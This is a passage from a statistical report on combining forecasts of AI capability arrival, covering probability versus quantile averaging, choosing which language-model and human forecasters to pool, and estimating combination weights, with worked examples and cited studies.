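A pool drawn mostly from correlated families therefore needs little extremizing. With a starting point of 1% and a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier for three forecasters is 1.15 and the pool rises only from 2.9% to 3.4%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar likewise find that the need for extremizing grows with the number of forecasters and the diversity of their information, and disappears when they all use the same information. When the starting point is unknown, not extremizing is safer than applying a factor taken from geopolitical forecasts.

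### Forecasts of dates

A forecast of when a capability will arrive usually gives a probability for every possible deadline. Suppose that in early 2024, two forecasters predicted when AI systems would cross some threshold. Their forecasts are bell curves with medians of mid-2027 and mid-2032, each with a standard deviation of 18 months.

An analyst can pool them by averaging probabilities, which means choosing a deadline and averaging the two chances of a crossing by then. The alternative is to average quantiles, which means choosing a probability and averaging the dates at which the two forecasters reach it. The forecasters reach 10% in mid-2025 and mid-2030, to the nearest half-year, so the quantile average reaches it around the start of 2028. (Averaging single-date forecasts, such as the 18, 21 and 33 months used earlier, amounts to averaging quantiles at one point if each date is a median.)

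| Deadline | Earlier forecaster | Later forecaster | Average of probabilities | Average of quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 63% | 0.1% | 32% | 9% |
| End of 2029 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| End of 2031 | 99.9% | 37% | 68% | 91% |

Both methods give a median at the end of 2029, but their spreads differ. Averaging probabilities produces a curve with two humps and a standard deviation of 2.9 years. Averaging quantiles produces a single bell curve with the original forecasts' standard deviation of 1.5 years. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes averaging quantiles as preserving the forecasts' shared shape. Pooling log-odds at each deadline would produce a still narrower curve, with a probability of 5% by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2031.

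The two rules differ most in the middle years. Each forecaster gives only a 15% chance that the crossing will happen in 2029 or 2030, so averaging their probabilities also gives 15%, while averaging their quantiles gives 50%. The 50% is reasonable if both forecasters misread the same evidence, with one predicting too early a date and the other too late, but not if one assumes that recent progress will continue and the other assumes that it will stall, because neither scenario makes 2029 or 2030 likely.

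*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) showed that the two methods always give the same mean but that averaging quantiles gives a smaller variance. The quantile average did better on growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, both where the average of probabilities was overconfident and where it was underconfident.

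Evidence from specialist panels is less favourable to quantile averaging. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies in which experts estimated uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the quantile average was accurate. These studies are probably a better guide to panels on dangerous capabilities than economic forecasts are, because economists forecast the same few quantities every quarter and soon learn the results.

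Neither averaging probabilities nor averaging quantiles gives calibrated forecasts in general, even if the individual forecasters are calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasters, in which the pooled forecast has an expected squared error of 2.8. The average of probabilities implies a variance of 4.2 and the average of quantiles implies 3.5, so both methods give ranges that are too wide. If the forecasters were overconfident, both ranges would be narrower, and the range from averaging quantiles would become too narrow first.

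With three or more forecasters, an analyst can also take the median probability at each deadline. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. If a third forecaster joined the two above with a median date of mid-2028 and the same standard deviation, the combined forecast would be identical to the third one. Taking the median limits the influence of extreme forecasters, but in this example it would put the chance of a crossing after the end of 2031 at only 1%, compared with 21% for the mean of the three probabilities.

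Averaging quantiles can also fail when a forecaster thinks an AI capability may never arrive. If the forecaster gives this a 30% chance, their probability of arrival never exceeds 70%, so they have no 80th-percentile date to average. Averaging probabilities still works because the forecaster has a probability for every deadline. It is therefore the better default when forecasters disagree about whether a capability will ever arrive, or when their dates depend on incompatible assumptions about progress.

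## Choosing which forecasters to include

An analyst who wants more forecasts for a pool can run the same language model again, add another model from its family, or add one from a different family. Running the same model again is easiest but usually adds the least information, because most of a model's error is the same in every run.

### More samples from one model

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a language model research the same question separately. Each copy chooses its own searches, so one may miss an article that another finds. The researchers generated 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 prediction-market questions and averaged random samples of different sizes. The Brier score improved sharply as the sample grew from one forecast to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen.

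The formula for equally good forecasters explains this pattern. Averaging n runs gives 1 − 1/n of the improvement that averaging an unlimited number would give, whatever the correlation between runs. Five runs give 80% of it, ten 90% and fifteen 93%.

The correlation determines how large that improvement can be. On a set of questions from ForecastBench, a single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. The mean of an unlimited number of runs would score about 0.1135, which implies an error correlation of 0.96 between runs. The same figures imply that two runs typically differed by about 10 percentage points on the same question, so an analyst still needs several runs to get a stable forecast from such a system.

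Extra runs of the same model sometimes don't improve its forecasts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had each of four models predict ten times how 26 crowdfunding campaigns would rank by money raised. Combining the ten runs improved three models' rankings slightly and made the fourth's much worse, so the average change was close to zero. Each ranking already combined hundreds of comparisons between pairs of campaigns, and every run used the same summaries, so there was probably little randomness left to remove.

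### Dividing a budget among models

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested how best to divide five samples among five models. Four were general-purpose models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. The fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that Mantic had trained further on about 10,000 forecasting questions. The test used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems, such as whether Discord would announce plans to go public before July. All five models received the same research, which Mantic's system had gathered in advance, so differences between their forecasts did not come from differences in research.

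A forecast that gave probability p to what happened scored 100 × (1 + log₂ p), so always saying 50% would score 0 and perfect foresight would score 100. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, an earlier account of the work, reports that the extra training raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Predicting the previous tournament's base rate of 18.8% for every question would have scored 22.3.

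With at most three samples from any model, there are 101 possible teams. The researchers scored each team's average forecast. They then compared the best team with the best team that excluded a given member, repeating this for each member to see how hard it was to replace.

| Model | Samples in the best team | Points lost without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Gpt-oss-120b with extra training | 2 | 0.6 |
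| GPT-5 | 1 | Under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | Under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 ranked only third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts were less similar to those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that the team could drop either one with almost no loss of accuracy, but it might need to keep one of them. Removing models one at a time makes both seem unnecessary, because the remaining one still supplies similar forecasts.

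The exact figures deserve little trust. The researchers chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, which favours teams that got lucky on them, and they gave no confidence intervals. If swapping one sample for another typically changes a team's score on a question by 8 points, the average change over 113 questions would have a standard error of about 0.75. Grok 4's 1.7 points would then be a little more than two standard errors, and the specially trained model's 0.6 would be less than one. Mantic also built one of the two models that were hardest to replace.

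The general pattern is more certain because it follows from the identity for squared errors. If several models are equally accurate, averaging the two whose forecasts differ most gives the lowest squared error.

### Selecting by what each model adds

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proposes a selection rule for true-or-false questions that accounts for both the accuracy of the models and the overlap between them. The rule measures, in bits, how much the models' answers reduce uncertainty about the right answer. A statement that is equally likely to be true or false has one bit of uncertainty, and the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits. The rule starts with the model that removes the most uncertainty, then repeatedly adds whichever model removes the most of what remains.

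Suppose the first model is right 80% of the time. One candidate is just as accurate but gives the same answer as the first model on 95% of statements, so adding it removes only another 0.02 bits of uncertainty. A second candidate is right only 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of the first model's, so adding it removes another 0.08 bits. The rule therefore picks the second candidate, even though it is less accurate. The paper proves that if all the models' errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models.

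The researchers tried the rule on 12 models and 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. They used 80% of the statements to choose the models and the rest to test them. A team of five chosen by the rule was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a team of the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. In one typical run, the rule's fifth choice, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was ten percentage points less accurate than its first, GPT-5-chat. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so the rule's team improved on it only slightly.

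Selecting models for their differences with too little regard for accuracy worked less well. Another rule, which rewarded accuracy but penalised any overlap between answers, chose GPT-4.1-nano, the second least accurate of the 12 models, as its third member. The rule's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that choosing the models that behaved most differently did not consistently improve forecasts. Its results favoured a crowd that represented each distinct group of models.

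The information rule is of little direct use for dangerous capabilities because it needs too many settled questions. To apply it, an analyst must estimate how often each pattern of answers occurs when a statement is true and when it is false. Five models can produce 32 patterns, and twelve can produce 4,096. The researchers found that the estimates became unreliable for large teams even with thousands of statements, so an analyst with twenty settled questions needs a simpler test.

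### When a weaker forecaster does harm

In the main experiment by Csaszar and colleagues, adding forecasters usually made the result worse. Twenty language models, three investors and a group of 346 managers ranked 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each ranking and the final order, where 1 would be a perfect match.

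| Ranking | Correlation with the final order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| The three best models | 0.69 |

The only pair that scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, and with 30 projects the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the larger ensembles beat Gemini, and those with weaker members did worse still. Two of the three best models were versions of GPT-5, so one family had two thirds of the weight in the ensemble of those three.

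A rough formula shows why the investor did harm. If two rankings have correlations of a and b with the outcome and c with each other, their average has a correlation with the outcome of about

(a + b) / √(2 + 2c).

Adding the investor's ranking to Gemini's would improve on Gemini's score of 0.74 only if the correlation between the two rankings were below 0.29. The reported result implies that it was about 0.58. Adding GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, would help at any correlation below 0.92. A strong second forecaster can therefore help even if its ranking is quite similar to the first, but a weak one has to be very different.

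The comparison with the best single model is also unfair to pools, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best. In the second sample, of 26 campaigns, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 scored 0.69. Claude models ranked near the bottom of the language models in the first sample, although they did well on most standard benchmarks. An analyst who picked a Claude model for its reputation would have done better with the ensemble of the three best models. The tournament also scored only how well forecasters ranked the projects, so a pool could not score higher for better calibration.

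For probabilities, the identity for squared errors gives an exact test. Let P be the Brier score of an existing pool of n forecasters, C the candidate's Brier score, and D the average squared difference between the pool's forecasts and the candidate's. If the candidate joins with equal weight, the new score is

(nP + C)/(n + 1) − nD/(n + 1)².

This is better than P whenever

D > (C − P)(n + 1)/n.

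The test is the earlier break-even condition, restated so that it does not require an error correlation. When the existing pool is a single forecaster, D must be more than twice the gap in accuracy. The test also works for dates. In the earlier example, two trend models typically miss by 10 and 12 months, so the gap in squared error is 44. Averaging them helps only if their forecasts typically differ by more than √88, or about 9.4, months.

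Two results from Alur and colleagues fall on opposite sides of this line. They combined their system's forecasts with prediction-market prices on two sets of questions and found the weights that gave the best Brier score. Those weights let us calculate D and the score of a plain average.

| Questions | Better forecaster | Weaker forecaster | D needed | Actual D | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
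| Actively traded markets | Market, 0.111 | AIA Forecaster, 0.126 | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.107 |
| ForecastBench market questions | AIA Forecaster, 0.075 | Market, 0.097 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.078 |

The weaker forecaster improves the average on the first set and harms it on the second. The second result is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the market's best weight ran from 0% to 58%. (Unequal weights can make room for forecasters that fail this test, and Peng and colleagues used them to combine pairs of weaker models, as the next section describes.)

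### Letting models read one another's forecasts

Forecasters can also exchange their reasoning before the analyst pools their forecasts, as members of a Delphi panel do. Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested this in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 questions from the tournament that Aitchison and colleagues used. Each member of a three-model group made a forecast, read the other two forecasts and their reasoning, and then revised its own. Groups contained either all three models or three copies of one, and their members had either the same background information or different parts of it.

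The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
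| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The mixed groups improved by about 4%, and the groups of copies became slightly worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers ran four tests and none of the results meets the threshold of 0.0125 that the usual correction would set in place of 0.05. However, when all members had the same information, the changes in the two kinds of group differed by 0.040, or roughly 2.5 standard errors. The mixed groups were also more accurate before any exchange, which is what pooling different models should achieve. The study did not measure whether the three models' errors were less correlated than those of three copies.

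Sharing forecasts among copies of one model can improve accuracy if it leads to new evidence. Alur and colleagues gave ten forecasts and the reasoning behind them to another copy of the model. When this supervisor combined the forecasts by reasoning alone, its Brier score was 0.1168, worse than the plain average's 0.1140. When it instead searched for evidence on the points where the ten disagreed, and changed the average only if it was highly confident, its score improved to 0.1125.

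An exchange between forecasters also makes their forecasts more dependent on one another. Agreement afterwards is weak evidence that they had reached the same view separately, so an analyst who plans an exchange should record everyone's first forecast beforehand.

### A procedure for building the pool

The evidence supports a procedure with four steps, of which only the last requires settled questions.

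1. Average the runs of each language model, so that it enters the pool once and extra runs don't give it extra weight. Five to ten runs are enough.
2. Sort the forecasters into families, starting from the developer for language models and from the data and method for trend models. Peng and colleagues reduced 313 combinations of model, prompt and information to 91 families in a similar way, although they counted GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini as separate families. From each family they kept the combination that had answered the most questions. Choosing on that basis avoids favouring one that was merely lucky.
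3. Drop near-duplicates, including any from different developers. Two models are near-duplicates if a run of one differs from a run of the other by no more than two runs of the same model differ.
4. Start with the forecaster that has the best record and test each of the others with the condition on D. Admit a weaker forecaster only if it passes.

Suppose the best language model has a Brier score of 0.160, and an analyst considers four candidates in the order shown below. The second column gives each candidate's own Brier score, and D is the candidate's distance from the pool at the time the analyst considers it.

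| Candidate | Brier score | D | D needed | Decision | Pool's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same developer | 0.165 | 0.006 | 0.010 | Leave out | 0.160 |
| A model from a different developer | 0.170 | 0.030 | 0.020 | Include | 0.1575 |
| An expert panel | 0.180 | 0.045 | 0.034 | Include | 0.155 |
| A trend model | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.060 | Leave out | 0.155 |

The first candidate is the most accurate of the four, but it is too similar to the model already in the pool. The panel is less accurate than the model from a different developer but improves the pool just as much, by 0.0025, because its forecasts differ more from the pool's. The trend model's forecasts differ most from the pool's, but not by enough to offset its larger errors.

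The analyst will usually know D much better than the gap in accuracy. With 40 settled questions, the measured gap between the panel and the pool would have a standard error of about 0.027, which is larger than the gap itself. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.005. Calculating D requires no outcomes, so the analyst can measure it on open questions about dangerous capabilities. The analyst can estimate the gap from each forecaster's record on ordinary questions, but that record may be a poor guide to capability questions, and many panels and trend models have hardly any record.

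When the difference in Brier score between a candidate and the pool is unknown, the analyst can calculate how large it would have to be for the candidate to make the pool worse. In the example, the panel would make the pool worse only if its Brier score were more than 0.030 above the pool's. The analyst should include the panel unless there is a reason to think its score is that much higher.

Even this does not work for forecasts of catastrophe. If the pool's forecast is 0.3% and a candidate's is 6%, D is about 0.003, and no forecaster has a long enough record on such events to detect a gap in accuracy that small. The analyst then has to judge whether the candidate answered the same question and whether it used evidence or a method that the pool lacks.

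## Choosing the weights

A forecaster that makes a plain average worse can still improve a pool if it gets a smaller weight. In an earlier example, two trend models typically missed by 10 and 12 months, and with an error correlation of 0.8 their average typically missed by 10.4 months. Giving the better model 92% of the weight reduces the typical miss to 9.98 months, which is only 0.02 months better than using that model alone. An analyst who has to estimate the weights from a short record will usually lose more accuracy than that through errors in the weights.

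### The best weights for two forecasters

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and based the weights on each set's past errors. Suppose two unbiased forecasters have typical errors of s₁ and s₂, with an error correlation of r. If the weights must add up to one, the pool's squared error is lowest when the first forecaster's weight is

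w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂).

The second forecaster gets the remaining weight. If the errors are independent, the formula reduces to s₂²/(s₁² + s₂²), so each weight is inversely proportional to the forecaster's squared error. Typical errors of 1 and 1.25 then give weights of 61% and 39%.

With the same typical errors and a correlation of 0.9, the weights are 1.4 and −0.4. If the forecasts are 24 and 30 months, the pooled forecast is 1.4 × 24 − 0.4 × 30 = 21.6 months, which is earlier than both.

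At a correlation of 0.9, the second forecaster's weight is negative because its errors tend to be in the same direction as the first's, but larger. When the first is one month too late, the second is on average 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 months too late, so a later date from the second than from the first suggests that both are too late. At a correlation of 0.7, the second is on average only 0.875 months too late, and a later date from the second suggests that the first is too early. The second weight changes sign at a correlation of 0.8. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that, in general, both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller typical error divided by the larger.

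The table shows the pool's error variance when the analyst chooses weights for one correlation and the true correlation is the other.

| Weights | Variance if r = 0.9 | Variance if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and −0.4 (best for r = 0.9) | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 (best for r = 0.7) | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Better forecaster alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.61 and 0.39 (ignoring the correlation) | 1.15 | 1.03 |
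| Equal weights | 1.20 | 1.08 |

Weights of 1.4 and −0.4 give a variance 5% lower than using the better forecaster alone if the analyst has the correlation right, but 23% higher if the correlation is really 0.7. Mistakes of this size are common. If the true correlation is 0.8, an estimate from 20 settled questions will fall between about 0.55 and 0.92, which puts the first forecaster's weight between 0.74 and 1.55, even if the analyst knows both typical errors exactly.

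### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists have repeatedly found that plain averages of forecasts do at least as well as averages with weights calculated to be optimal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the puzzle's name to Stock and Watson (2004), whose *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* tested combinations of forecasts based on up to 73 economic indicators per country. The usual explanation is that weights calculated from a limited record contain errors. Smith and Wallis (2009) supported this explanation with simulations in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*.

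Claeskens and colleagues give a formula for the cost. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, the pool's error variance equals what a fixed weight would give, plus

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the difference between the two forecasts).

A fixed weight that differs from the best one by d also increases the expected squared error, by d² times the same variance. Estimated weights that are right on average therefore beat equal weights only if their standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and 50%.

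If two forecasters have typical errors of 1 and 1.25 and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the best weight on the first is 85%, which is 35 points above equal weighting. The standard error of the estimated weight falls to 35 points after about 12 settled questions, so estimated weights are better than equal weights with any longer record. But if the second forecaster's typical error is only 5% larger than the first's, the best weight is 58%, and the analyst needs about 216 questions before estimated weights are better.

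A larger pool has more weights to estimate. With five forecasters and 20 settled questions, estimating all the weights typically makes the pool's error variance about 27% higher than it would be with the best weights.

Claeskens and colleagues checked their theory by simulating two forecasters a million times, using 30 past observations to estimate the weights. The table shows three of their cases.

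| Larger typical error ÷ smaller | Equal weights | Weights from error sizes only | Weights from the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 1.51 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

The figures are error variances, so they are comparable only within a row. The full formula does worse than equal weights when the forecasters are about equally good. It does much better when one forecaster is clearly worse, but weights that ignore the correlation achieve most of that gain with much less risk.

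Smith and Wallis also support ignoring the correlation. When two forecasters' errors are correlated, a run of unusually hard questions increases both average errors, so the ratio between them stays fairly stable. With typical errors of 1 and 1.25, a correlation of 0.7 and 20 questions, the weight that ignores the correlation has a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 25 for the full formula.

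Even a perfectly estimated weight may be out of date by the time the analyst uses it. Stock and Watson found that forecasts based on individual indicators were unstable over time, and that the most successful combinations responded least to recent performance. Forecasts of AI capabilities may be at least as unstable. A trend model that assumes slow progress could have the best record until progress speeds up, and a weight based on that record would be largest just when the model begins to fail.

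*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes less of the puzzle to errors in the weights. It argues that these errors have little effect on measured accuracy in large samples, and that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before a test can distinguish their forecasts. The example with a best weight of 85% is consistent with this. In that example, estimated weights are worth using after about a dozen questions, but the analyst would need about 170 to show, at two standard errors, that the best weights beat equal ones. Finding no difference in a short backtest is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't matter.

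#### Yes-or-no questions need far more data

These calculations apply to forecasts of dates and other quantities. Probability forecasts are harder to weight because most of a forecaster's squared error on a yes-or-no question comes from chance.

Suppose one forecaster's errors are typically 25% larger than the other's, and the errors are unrelated. The best weights are then 61% for the more accurate forecaster and 39% for the other. If the two are forecasting dates, weights estimated from their past errors start to do better than equal weights after about 22 settled questions. If they are forecasting events that each have a 30% chance, and they typically misjudge that chance by 10 and 12.5 percentage points, this takes about 700 questions.

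Weighting each forecaster by the inverse of its Brier score avoids most of the estimation error but achieves little, because the weights are nearly equal. The expected Brier scores of 0.220 and 0.226 give weights of 50.6% and 49.4%.

### Learned weights for language models

Language models can answer enough questions to make learned weights (weights fitted to past results) worth testing. Peng and colleagues used questions from ForecastBench to test whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models, with every model in a group having answered the same set of more than 1,000 questions. For each group, they learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They then compared every pair of weaker models with the group's best single model.

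| Rule | Groups in which at least one pair matched the best model | Pairs that matched it | Pairs that beat both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Mean, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |
| Log-odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |

"Matched" here means the pair's Brier score was at least as good. Learned weights beat equal weights for 85% of the 1,121 pairs when averaging probabilities, and for 77% when averaging log-odds.

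The 11 successful groups are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers picked the successful pairs in hindsight. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, and the best of 70 will look good partly through luck. An analyst who had to choose a pair beforehand would not necessarily have chosen that one. The figure of 28% is closer to what a random choice would achieve. (Hindsight also favoured the other side, since the researchers chose each group's best model by its score on the test questions.)

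Unlike ordinary weights, the learned weights did not have to add up to one, and in 9 of the 16 groups the best pair's weights added up to about 0.8 or less. In one group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.23, so if both forecasts were 50%, the pooled forecast was 34%. Lowering the forecast this way corrects a tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes", which is separate from deciding which model to trust more.

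To see how much of the gain came from such corrections, the researchers adjusted single weaker models to fit the training questions. The best adjusted model matched the group's best original model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. Combining models therefore seems to have provided a gain beyond the correction, although choosing the best pair in hindsight affects this comparison too.

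In the seven other groups, which contained mostly newer models, the weights added up to roughly one, and the best pairs' weights were often close to equal. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, for example, had weights of 0.53 and 0.46. Pools larger than pairs added little benefit. At least one pool matched the best model in 12 groups when pools had three members, and in 11 groups when they had four or five.

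The researchers split the questions at random instead of by date, so the training and test questions came from the same period. An analyst forecasting dangerous capabilities has to learn weights from past questions and apply them to later ones, possibly with newer models.

#### Learning from questions the models have already seen

Douven tested learned weights on fifteen models' answers to questions from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The models had no web access. Douven fitted two methods to 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and tested them on 94 that resolved later, after every model's training data ended.

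| Method | Brier score on the 94 later questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, which learns one weight per model | 0.241 |
| Answering 50% to everything | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Plain average of the 15 models | 0.313 |

The regression beat the plain average by 0.072, but always forecasting 50% would have achieved seven eighths of that improvement. The regression was better than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a few of them. The result shows that a plain average of poor forecasts can be worse than always forecasting 50%, but it is much weaker evidence that the regression had found the right weights.

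Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, as expected from the two-forecaster formula when errors are highly correlated. The size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to its accuracy (rank correlation −0.08) but moderately correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48).

The training questions were older, so some models' training data may have included the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and on 44% of those that resolved afterwards. Rankings also differed between the original set of 208 questions and the 94 later ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second of the 15 models to ninth, while the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

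Contamination of this kind can distort even a simple weighting rule. Suppose two models would both have a Brier score of 0.20 on new questions, but one has memorized the answers to half of the old questions and scores 0 on those, which lowers its average on the old questions to 0.10. Weighting by the inverse of the Brier score then gives it two thirds of the weight, although the two models should be weighted equally. An analyst should therefore learn weights only from forecasts that the models made before the outcomes were known, or at least from questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended.

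### One vote per family

An analyst with few settled questions can still avoid giving a large family too much influence. The simplest way is to give every family the same weight and divide that weight equally among the models in the family.

Suppose a pool contains seven forecasts for the end of 2027. The two hacking trends give 70% and 62%, four language models from one developer give 80%, 85%, 85% and 90%, and an expert panel gives 35%. The trends use different tests but the same method, so the analyst counts them as one family.

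| Family | Family average | Total weight in a plain average | Total weight with one vote per family | Weight per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 85% | 57% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Two trend models | 66% | 29% | 33% | 16.7% |
| Expert panel | 35% | 14% | 33% | 33.3% |

The plain average of the seven forecasts is 72%. Giving each family equal weight lowers the pooled forecast to 62%, and it would stay there if the developer released ten more models whose forecasts also averaged 85%.

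The earlier pool had five forecasters from one family and one from another, with error correlations of 0.9 within a family and 0.6 between families. Adding the larger family's four extra members raised the plain average's error variance from 0.80s² to 0.83s². Giving each family half of the weight lowers the variance to 0.78s², so the extra members slightly improve the forecast.

Giving each family one vote is a mistake if forecasters in the same family are no more alike than forecasters in different families. If every correlation in this example were 0.6, the plain average would have a variance of 0.67s² and the family-weighted average would have a variance of 0.72s². The loss from wrongly grouping the forecasters would be about as large as the gain from grouping them correctly.

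With a rough idea of the correlations, the analyst can choose something in between. If a is the correlation within a family and b the correlation between families, the similarity specific to the family is q = (a − b)/(1 − b). When all the forecasters are equally accurate, the best weight for a family of m members is proportional to

m / (1 + (m − 1)q).

This is the effective number calculated after removing the error that all families share. Each family gets one vote if q is 1, and each forecaster gets one if q is 0. In the example with correlations of 0.9 and 0.6, q is 0.75, so the family of five gets 1.25 votes and the single forecaster gets one. Because the family members are so similar, the resulting weights of 56% and 44% improve on one vote per family by less than 0.003s².

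### How climate scientists weight related models

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because research centres borrow one another's code. Knutti and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, gave each model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)).

Here Dᵢ is the distance between the model's output and the observed climate, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between its output and that of another model, j. The sum covers all the other models. The constant σ_D sets how quickly a model's weight falls as Dᵢ grows, and σ_S sets how close two models' outputs must be for the models to count as related.

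The numerator gives accurate models more weight. The denominator counts the model plus its near-copies, so five identical models get a fifth of a vote each. If each model instead counts as three quarters of a copy of each other model, each gets 1/(1 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.25 votes and the five together get 1.25, as in the effective-number rule.

Climate researchers can't yet check projections for 2100 against observations, so they test the weights by treating one model's simulation as the real climate. They weight the other models by how well they match the simulated past, then check how well the weighted pool predicts the simulated future. Brunner and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, using simulations from an older generation of models as the substitute for reality. Weighting improved the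 skill of the projections by about 17% on average.

The simulated climate comes from a model that may share assumptions with the models under test, so the test cannot reveal a flaw that they all have.

A scheme that measures relatedness by output would also penalise two models that agree because both are right, and it could penalise the strongest language models for this reason.

Tracing where the models came from avoids the problem. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the ancestry of 167 climate models from published descriptions and identified 12 main families. Models in the same family often behaved alike. Two generations of models differed in how much warming they predicted from a given rise in carbon dioxide. Weighting by family or ancestry partly removed this difference, which suggests that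 part of it came from which families had contributed the most models.

Analysts who pool AI forecasts have less information, because developers publish little about their training data or which models they used to train others. For each forecast, analysts can record the developer, base model, search tool and sources, and then check for similarities between forecasts that may reveal connections missing from these records.

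### Moving from equal weights to learned ones

An analyst need not choose between family votes and learned weights, because a blend of the two usually has a smaller expected error than either. The formula for the cost of estimated weights also indicates how much to blend. With N independent settled questions, the learned weights should get a share of about

N / (N + N₀),

where N₀ is roughly the number of questions at which learned and equal weights would perform equally well. The family votes get the rest. In the example of two forecasters with unrelated mistakes, one typically 25% larger than the other's, N₀ was about 20 for dates and 700 for yes-or-no questions. More evenly matched forecasters would have a larger N₀.

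| Independent settled questions | Share for learned weights, dates | Share for learned weights, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26% | 1% |
| 40 | 67% | 5% |
| 200 | 91% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 59% |

The 40 capability questions in an earlier example were equivalent to seven independent questions. Suppose two families have such a record and the learned weights are 75% and 25%. For dates, the analyst would give the better family 0.26 × 75% + 0.74 × 50% = 56.5% of the weight. For yes-or-no questions, it would get 50.2%, which is so close to an equal split that the adjustment is hardly worth making.

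The analyst should fix N₀ before looking at the results, because otherwise it is easy to choose the value that favours a preferred forecaster. It is also safer to learn one weight per family than one per forecaster, to base the weights on the size of the errors and ignore their correlations, and to require that the weights are positive and add up to one. The analyst should correct for any general tendency to forecast too high or too low in a separate step, so that a reader can see how much the weights and the correction each contribute.

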